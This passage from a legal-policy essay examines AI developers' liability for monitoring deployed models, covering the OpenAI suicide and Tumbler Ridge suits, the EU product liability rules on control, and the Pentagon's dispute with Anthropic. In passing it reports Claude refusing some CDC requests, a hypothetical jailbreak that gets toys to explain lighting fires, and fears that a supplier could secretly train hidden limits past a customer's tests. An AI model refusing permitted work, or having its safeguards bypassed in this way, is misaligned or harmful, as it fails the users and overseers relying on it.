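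In *Raine* and the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI was overseeing the users of its own chatbot. The cases still matter to a developer deciding whether to monitor its customers' products, because software that flags a ChatGPT user's messages could also flag children's messages to a customer's talking bear.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the company's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages but that no meaningful intervention followed, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC. They also alleged that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg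 Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

The parents' case rests mainly on defective design and a failure to warn, not on the flags, which help show that OpenAI knew about the danger and that a practical precaution was available. If OpenAI had never scanned Adam's messages, his parents could have brought much the same claims and argued that it should have scanned them, and OpenAI would have had no answer to that argument. But the parents would have lost some good evidence, including anything in the flags that might support punitive damages.

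OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its safety testing could help support the defence, mentioned earlier, that it took reasonable precautions. It also argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That figure could also hurt OpenAI, because a family's lawyer can reply that ChatGPT had detected the danger each time it recommended help.

ChatGPT stores users' chats, so the conversations would exist even if nobody at OpenAI monitored them. Monitoring adds the flags and any staff notes. Plaintiffs may also have trouble getting the conversations. In the Connecticut case, Adams's estate says OpenAI declined to hand over Soelberg's full chat history, so the estate had to start with what he had posted online.

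### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She had already killed her mother and half-brother at home. Around two dozen other people were injured.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company closed it. OpenAI considered telling the police but did not, Associated Press (2026) reports. Some members of its safety team had urged it to, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). She then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

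The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with severe brain injuries, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. They alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's plans and "took no steps to act upon this knowledge", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. The allegation omits that OpenAI closed the attacker's account. In April, the family replaced the Canadian suit with a federal one in California, and other victims' families also sued. Thirty people who were present at the shooting joined them in September. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the attack.

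Much of the dispute is now about who made the decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. No court has decided which account is right.

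The families' claim rests more directly on oversight than the claim in *Raine* does. They argue that OpenAI had to call the police because of what its staff had learned. American law does not usually require anyone to warn strangers about another person's plans, but *Tarasoff* (1976) is an exception. In that case, California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who recognises that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A court would have to decide whether a company that reviews a user's messages is enough like a therapist to have a similar duty. It could also apply the Illinois court's reasoning about the insurer's visits to the building site, and ask whether OpenAI was careful in looking for violent users once it had taken on that job.

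OpenAI did use its right to shut off access when it banned the attacker's account, but the suits suggest two limits to relying on that right. The ban didn't protect the company from a claim that it should have done more. It also left OpenAI unable to see what the attacker was doing until she returned under another account, which nobody connected with her.

A hypothetical example shows how such claims could influence a developer. Each year, its filters flag 1,000 accounts whose users discuss violent attacks, and two of those users go on to commit one. Courts award $50 million for each attack by a user the developer flagged but didn't report, and nothing if it never scanned. Flagging the accounts without reporting them therefore costs the developer $100 million a year, while not scanning costs nothing. Reporting all 1,000 users to the police costs $10 million in staff time and lost customers,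 and 998 of the people reported would have hurt nobody.

If courts also held developers liable for failing to scan, not scanning would cost $100 million too, and reporting everyone would be the cheapest choice. Developers would then report too much, much as some hosts remove material after doubtful copyright complaints because of the legal risk. Which of these results is more likely depends on whether families can win against a developer that never scanned, which remains undecided in both *Raine* and the Tumbler Ridge suits.

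### What the companies did next

OpenAI has publicly moved towards closer monitoring. After reports of harmful conversations, it announced changes to help ChatGPT recognise distress, designed parental controls and promised stronger safeguards for conversations about suicide. It admitted that its safeguards could break down in long chats. In October 2025 it said GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That figure measures the chatbot's responses, so it is little evidence of whether staff now review more messages. Character.AI also pointed to safety features it introduced after Garcia sued.

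Lawsuits were only one of the pressures on these companies. In August 2025, the month the Raine family sued, more than 40 state attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies about sexually inappropriate chatbot conversations with children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is conducting a separate criminal investigation. The companies also received a great deal of bad publicity. A company might have added the same safeguards for any of these reasons.

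OpenAI's policy on reporting users to the police is harder to interpret. In April 2026, after the first American suits over Tumbler Ridge, it published an account of its safety policies, saying that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Altman also apologised to the town for not alerting the police. But the attack came eight months after the flag, so under a strict reading of "imminent", the company might still not have reported the user. Kwon said the company consults specialists in mental health and law enforcement about when to report. None of these statements gives the number of users it has reported, before or after the attack.

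Even less is known about the oversight of other companies' systems. Neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have announced that it will review its partners' models more, or less, because of these suits. A reduction in oversight would also be hard for outsiders to see, because companies publicise new parental controls but have no reason to announce that a partner has stopped asking for test results or that lawyers have told staff to put fewer warnings in writing.

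The cases are also a poor sample. A plaintiff can cite a flag only against a company that flagged messages, so a developer that monitors nobody will never appear in a case like Tumbler Ridge. Lawsuits are also uncommon when a user gets help after a flag or when a report to the police prevents an attack. Three of the four disputes involve OpenAI. Its chatbot had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so the company would have attracted lawsuits however it handled safety.

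Better evidence would come from the companies' own records of how many conversations they scan, how many a person reads and how many they report. Researchers could compare those numbers before and after the suits, and compare ChatGPT with products that customers build through the API. If staff reviews of ChatGPT users doubled while reviews of API customers fell by half, OpenAI might be monitoring more where it expected to be sued anyway and less where it hoped the customer would be blamed. A change in the number of customers or in the filters could also produce that pattern.

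Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. Such a law would take the decision away from executives worried about publicity. But it would apply only to threats a company had noticed, so a company could avoid the duty by scanning fewer conversations unless lawmakers also required some monitoring.

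## The European Union's product liability rule on the manufacturer's control

American courts are still working out how far a developer is responsible for a product it can change after release, but European Union legislation has answered part of that question. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A manufacturer that can still update a product also remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

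A developer can't escape this liability by declining to monitor its customers, but it may be able to reduce the liability by releasing a model that it can no longer update. The rule is too new for anyone to know which developers will do so.

### What counts as control

Under the directive, a manufacturer has control over a product in two situations. The first is when it modifies the product or supplies a component such as an update, or "authorises or consents to" somebody else doing so. The second is when it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through another company.

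A manufacturer that is able to supply software updates or upgrades has control, even if it never supplies any. A developer that runs a model on its own servers will therefore almost always have control. The labour board's 2015 test for joint employers also counted unused control, while the 1996 statute on American lenders did not.

The definition of control doesn't mention monitoring, auditing or cutting a customer off. Reading a toymaker's logs doesn't give a developer control, and a developer that already has control doesn't lose it when it stops reading them. A shutdown right is harder to separate from control, because a developer that can switch off a hosted model can usually change it too. But a licence clause that ends a customer's right to use downloaded weights would not by itself let the developer update them.

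The directive covers software that people use over the internet as well as software on their own devices. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Parliament and Council, 2024). Services as such are not products, however, and the line between the two is unclear. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the European Law Institute, an independent research body, proposes asking whether the provider offers software as a tool for users or uses it to deliver a service. The institute thinks a companion chatbot for consumers would clearly be a product, but it expects the EU's highest court to settle where the line falls.

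Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover its losses from a cyberattack. People can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, loss of private data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work.

### How control changes a claim

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

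The court must first decide which date's expectations apply. This is normally the date when the manufacturer placed the product on the market, but if the manufacturer kept control after that, it is the date when that control ended. A chatbot released in 2027 and still on the developer's servers in 2028 will probably have to meet the expectations of 2028.

The manufacturer may argue that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from something the manufacturer controlled: software, a connected service, a substantial modification or a missing safety update.

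Under the development risk defence, the manufacturer may also argue that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, so a developer could argue that it only has to show that the defect was undiscoverable at release. The recitals support a stricter reading, because their main explanation of the defence mentions only the period of control. They also set the test as the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. A developer therefore gains nothing under this defence by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem.

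The directive does not require anyone to supply updates. But if a manufacturer could have supplied an update needed for safety and didn't, it can't avoid liability by showing that the danger arose after the sale. The manufacturer has a better defence if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

Keeping few records also protects a manufacturer less than it might in an American case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. The court can presume the same if the law required the product to keep logs and it kept none. If a claim is excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

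The recitals give some protection to a firm that acts on a problem. An update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective, and a recall does not create a presumption of a defect. A court may still consider the recall, so this protection is weaker than the evidence exclusions for truck cameras.

### The same flaw in two talking toys

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer supplies the same model to two toymakers. One toy uses the model through an API. The other contains a copy that its maker paid for, and it has no internet connection, so nobody can update it. In February 2028 a way to bypass the model's safeguards spreads among children. Each toy tells a child how to light a fire, and both children are burned.

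| | Toy using the API | Offline toy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer still have control? | Yes | No |
| Whose expectations of safety apply? | The public's in 2028 | The public's in 2027 |
| Can the developer argue that the defect arose after the sale? | No | Yes, but the argument is weak |
| When must the flaw have been impossible to discover? | Probably throughout the period of control | When the model went on the market |

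The developer of the API model will probably be liable if the trick could have been discovered before the accident. The toymaker will be liable too, as the maker of the finished product, and the child's family can claim the full amount from either. The developer has a defence if the toymaker's own design or instructions caused the defect, for example by telling the model to ignore a safety rule. The developer's contract with the toymaker can't limit what it owes the child.

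The developer is in a better position with the offline toy, but it could still be liable. The weights have not changed since the sale, so the weakness was probably already there, unnoticed. The developer's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the weakness in early 2027. If a good test at the time would have revealed it, the developer may be liable for both burns. Otherwise it may be liable only for the first, and since the offline toy's maker has the same defence, the child burned by that toy may get nothing. A court could avoid that result by deciding that a talking toy nobody can correct was already unsafe when it went on sale.

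Both families might have trouble proving causation. The European Law Institute warns that this can be hard when software only prompts a person to do something harmful, and national laws differ on how to treat such cases.

Most downloaded models are less clear-cut than the offline toy. A developer that has published weights can usually publish a corrected version in the same place, though it can't make anyone install it. The directive's text doesn't settle whether this counts as an "ability to supply" updates. If it does, the developer keeps control, under the directive, over copies it cannot reach. But a court could also read the definition as requiring a practical way to change the copy that caused the harm.

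### Free and open-source models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A university that gives away a model for research would normally be exempt. A toymaker that puts the university's model into a toy would be liable for defects in the model, and an injured child would have no claim against the university under the directive.

It is less certain how the exclusion applies to a company that publishes weights for free. According to the recitals, supplying software is commercial if it is done for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. A free product can also be commercial, as when a company gives it away in a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services might therefore fall outside the exclusion, but nobody has tested this in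 court.

The licence could also affect whether a developer qualifies for the open-source exclusion. The recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, study, change and share the software. Some AI developers publish weights but forbid certain dangerous uses. A court that took the description literally could hold that these models are not open-source, so a developer would lose the exclusion because it had set a safety condition. That would discourage one of the few kinds of oversight a developer has after publishing weights. It would mainly affect non-commercial developers, since commercial ones can't use the exclusion.

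### When a customer retrains the model

If a deployer substantially modifies, outside the developer's control, a model that it then puts on the market, the deployer is liable as the model's manufacturer, except for defects in parts of the model that the modification did not affect.

A change is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. If those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar test in the European Commission's guide to product rules, a test that officials designed for firmware updates and separate software patches. Such a test is hard to apply to a model, because a little retraining may change its behaviour in ways that nobody can list in advance.

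The researchers Hacker and Holweg have proposed a clearer line for AI, summarised in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). They would treat extensive retraining as a substantial change, but not minor adjustments or new written instructions to the model. Wherever courts draw the line, some deployers will try to stay below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about a similar rule in the EU's AI Act. A deployer could steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it had not made a substantial change, even if the effect was the same.

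A developer that authorised or consented to a change may remain liable for it, even if the change is substantial. In the earlier example, a university retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. One developer might sell the university access to a retraining tool and ask no questions, while another might read its plan, check its data and approve the project. The second developer has more clearly consented to the change, so it may be liable for a misdiagnosis when the first is not. This provision comes closer than any other in the directive to penalising a developer for supervising its customers.

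The size of the penalty depends on what courts accept as consent. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or by not prohibiting it, but the recitals don't extend this to modifications. If a court decides that selling a retraining tool is itself consent, both developers are liable and the second developer loses nothing by checking. The same uncertainty affects open weights, since a licence that lets everyone modify a model could be read as consent to every modification. That would make the developer responsible for changes it never heard about, so courts will probably interpret consent more narrowly.

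### Whether developers will use their control or give it up

Supporters of the rule expect it to make manufacturers use their control. Wagner (2024), a law professor in Berlin, summarises the principle in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* as liability following control. Digital technology moves control from users to manufacturers, as when a driver becomes a passenger in a self-driving car, and Wagner argues that manufacturers will weigh safety properly only if they bear the full cost of accidents. The German government gave a similar reason for its own law, arguing that manufacturers with continuing control can still prevent defects after a product has left the factory (Bundestag, *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

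But a developer decides how to release a model before it decides how carefully to maintain it. Suppose that flaws discovered after release would cause €400,000 of harm, and that spending €50,000 on fixes would reduce the harm to €100,000. A developer with control pays for all of the harm, so it would rather fix the flaws and pay €150,000 in total than ignore them and pay €400,000. If it gives up control, the harm stays at €400,000, but the developer pays only for the part caused by flaws that were discoverable at release. If that part is a fifth, it pays €80,000. The rule therefore gives a developer with control a strong reason to fix flaws, but the developer would save €70,000 by giving up control when it releases the model.

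The income from selling API access will often exceed that €70,000. The saving would also disappear if courts decided that being able to publish a new version counts as control. The incentive to give up control should therefore be strongest for a developer that earns little from hosting and was already thinking of selling downloads.

The industry's published objections mostly concern how far the liability extends. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, argued in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* that software developers often have no control over how others integrate their software, and could be liable despite contracts that limit their risk. ITI, a technology trade group, complained that the new rules would overlap with existing EU rules on software updates. At a Bundestag hearing in April 2026, the German chambers of industry and commerce objected that the bill covered more than EU law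 required and did too little to protect trade secrets. The federation of consumer organisations wanted victims to have a right to information before going to court, as the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports.

Law firms are telling clients to organise their control over products, which fits the supporters' view better. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to decide who is responsible for safety updates and to document how long they will support a product and why they stop. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) tells life science companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. This is compliance advice and doesn't show what the clients do. It also doesn't resolve a difficulty for a company that wants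 to stop supporting a model. The company can still supply updates after announcing the end of support, so on a literal reading it keeps control, though a victim's right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

### EU duties that require continued oversight

Other EU laws limit how much control a firm can give up. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial products that connect to a device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). From December 2027 they must also deal with security weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates.

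A maker of connected toys will therefore have to keep supporting its products after it sells them. The offline toy might fall outside the act because it connects to nothing. The act is also about cybersecurity, so it may not require the maker to fix a toy that talks about matches without having been hacked.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts continuing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weights models, but they don't forbid developers from publishing weights. They also don't amount to a general duty to supervise customers. Williams and colleagues note that the act already requires developers of general-purpose models to take some steps against harm further down the supply chain, such as sharing information. They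 discuss a further obligation that lawmakers could impose, which is to monitor customers' modifications and withdraw access where necessary.

The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, go further by requiring the provider to monitor the system after release and correct, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules. If a customer substantially modifies the system and becomes its new provider, the original provider must supply information and technical access. But these rules are not yet in force. A 2026 package of amendments "thinned the AI Act" and delayed a core part of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The delay moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

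For the next year, EU law will require the largest developers to keep assessing their own models, but most of them will be free to choose between offering a model through an API and releasing its weights. The liability rule can still influence that choice.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the national laws

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove fault and causation in negligence cases under national law. Wagner thought the proposal modest and saw no urgent need for it. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

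The withdrawal matters most where the Product Liability Directive doesn't apply. If a developer supervises a customer carelessly and a company loses money, the company has to rely on national negligence law, which differs from country to country. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

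The Product Liability Directive does not apply directly to companies, so it depends on national laws. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August 2026, according to Reed Smith, and Germany published its law on 27 October. But 13 of the 27 member states, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress by early November, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. The bill before Sweden's parliament would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a victim will probably have to sue under older rules, which may not cover hosted software.

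National differences could also affect what a developer gains by giving up control. Finland's draft law has no development risk defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). A developer could therefore be liable in Finland for the offline toy even if nobody could have discovered the flaw in 2027. Germany keeps the defence, except for genetic engineering.

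A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that the German law also lets courts order evidence from companies the victim has not sued, such as software suppliers. A family suing only the toymaker could ask for the developer's logs. If the developer refuses, the court does not presume that the toy was defective. A developer that kept no logs has nothing to hand over, so keeping records still carries some legal risk in such a case.

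## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department concerns exclusion from government contracts, not damages for an injury. It is relevant because the government treated a developer's ability to influence its deployed models as a reason to penalise it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the penalty, even though the government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model the department had installed.

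### From a contract term to two designations

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, in March 2025. The model's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not then regard these limits as a security risk. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

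That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift the bans on those two uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth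 also told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

Hegseth then signed two formal designation letters on the same day (Mondaq, *Two Courts, Two Postures*, 2026). The letters relied on different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
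|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

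The two sides were still negotiating when Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here". *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by thezvi, reproduces the email, in which Michael asked for one further change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with".

### What Anthropic could do to an installed model

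The commercial Claude service can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic had much less power over Claude Gov, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California case.

| Kind of influence | What Anthropic could do with Claude Gov |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | Set contract terms, but not enforce them technically |
| Monitoring | Nothing. Software scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores |
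| Refusals | Train the model before delivery to decline some requests |
| Updates | Offer a replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use |
| Suspension | Nothing once the department had installed the model |

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government's file did not explain how. By the time of the appeal, the government instead feared that Anthropic would secretly train limits into a future model before delivery and that the department's tests might miss them, according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Government lawyers argued in California that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them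 as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

That is a fair description of every developer's large AI models, not just Anthropic's. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. It said Anthropic was different because the department could no longer trust the company.

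The government also cited two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in the record shows that the company tried to stop it.

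### Two courts on the same facts

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and did not apply to a company arguing openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the friendly email of 4 March was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. She also read a government filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties just by accepting the contract terms on 27 February.

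The appeals court in Washington reasoned differently. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" in the 2018 act to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no bad motive required. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. That made manipulation a "certainty" under this definition, although Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

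Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals and on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The EU's product liability rule likewise treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control.

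Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 act to deal with "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that can enforce a term the department considers unreasonable must either give up the term or risk being called a national security threat. Her objection has some force because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If motive is irrelevant, the definition could cover many of these developers, and a supplier's main protection would be the department's own judgement about which refusals are dangerous.

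Both rulings can stand because the statutes are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces passages in which Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without losing defence work. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

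Other suppliers could protect themselves by setting fewer conditions if the refused term caused the designation, but they would only need to keep their negotiations over conditions quiet if public criticism caused it. There is evidence for both explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was about the contract term, but in a memo written six days later, Michael counted Anthropic's public statements against the company.

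The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

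### Why the military objects to a supplier's consent

The government's main argument is that commanders must know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Suppose Claude helps run a missile defence system and a crew has two minutes to respond to an attack. If the supplier takes an hour to answer the phone, the crew is no better off than if the supplier had refused. Even a supplier that always agrees creates a problem, because the crew has to plan for a refusal. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

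Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". One argument for this view is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

These are good reasons for the department to buy from somebody else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the California case, the department answered that its ordinary purchasing powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty, because the department originally got Claude through other companies. But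 Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin thought existing rules on subcontractors could probably handle it.

The department's position also has a drawback for safety. Amodei said the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, which a customer may not have. An "all lawful uses" clause settles who decides how a model is used, but the model may still be too unreliable for the task.

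### What a supplier might change

Fear of liability might lead a developer to give up its shutdown rights. Anthropic had no technical power to shut down Claude Gov once it was installed, and it lost anyway. Having that power would presumably have made things worse, because the government's original case depended on Anthropic having it. But giving it up does little to protect a supplier if courts also count training and possible updates as influence.

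Handing over the weights, with the right and the tools to retrain them, would do more to address the majority's concern. The department could then remove refusals itself and would not depend on the supplier for later versions. The supplier would also have almost no say over what the model became.

A supplier could decline defence work altogether, but it would have to do so early. Anthropic refused the new terms when Claude was already in the department's systems and in contractors' products. Staying out completely might also mean forbidding other customers to use the model in defence products, which is itself a restriction the supplier would have to enforce.

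A designation puts more pressure on a supplier than losing a contract does, because it also threatens the supplier's sales to defence contractors. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns $100 million a year from the department and another $200 million from contractors that use its model in defence work. It values a safety condition at $150 million a year, counting its reputation and the harm avoided. The developer would keep the condition if refusing to drop it meant losing only the department's $100 million, but would drop it if refusal led to a designation and the loss of all $300 million.

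Anthropic's real losses could be much larger. It told the California court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This litigant's estimate includes the effect of Hegseth's broader order to contractors, which Lin struck down. But more than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the measures, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

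The majority cited the disagreement over the overseas operation as a reason for the department to doubt Claude's reliability, and that disagreement became known after an Anthropic executive questioned how a customer was using the model. A cautious supplier might therefore make the easiest change and tell its staff not to ask about military uses at all. That would remove one of the few kinds of oversight available to a developer that cannot see its customer's prompts.

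### Whether suppliers changed their terms

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before the designation. It kept the remaining two despite the threat and then the penalty. One company's refusal is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, particularly as Anthropic told the court that removing these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. A supplier that cares less about such limits would give them up sooner.

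Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". The court record does not show whether OpenAI had previously offered stricter terms, so the agreement can't show that the threat to Anthropic changed OpenAI's terms.

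If other suppliers did drop conditions in 2026, the cause could be either the designation or Hegseth's order of 9 January, which required the "any lawful use" wording in every AI contract regardless of any designation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the terms each company offered before the order, in the seven weeks between it and the break with Anthropic, and after the break. If suppliers also began dropping conditions from contracts with allied governments, which the order did not cover, that would suggest they had become warier of setting conditions in general.

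Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about AI's risks. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the appeals court, argues that the ruling creates uncertainty for commercial firms that want to work with the military. These are predictions by interested parties, like the grain dealers' warnings in the Cargill case.

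## Proposed protections for AI developers that oversee others

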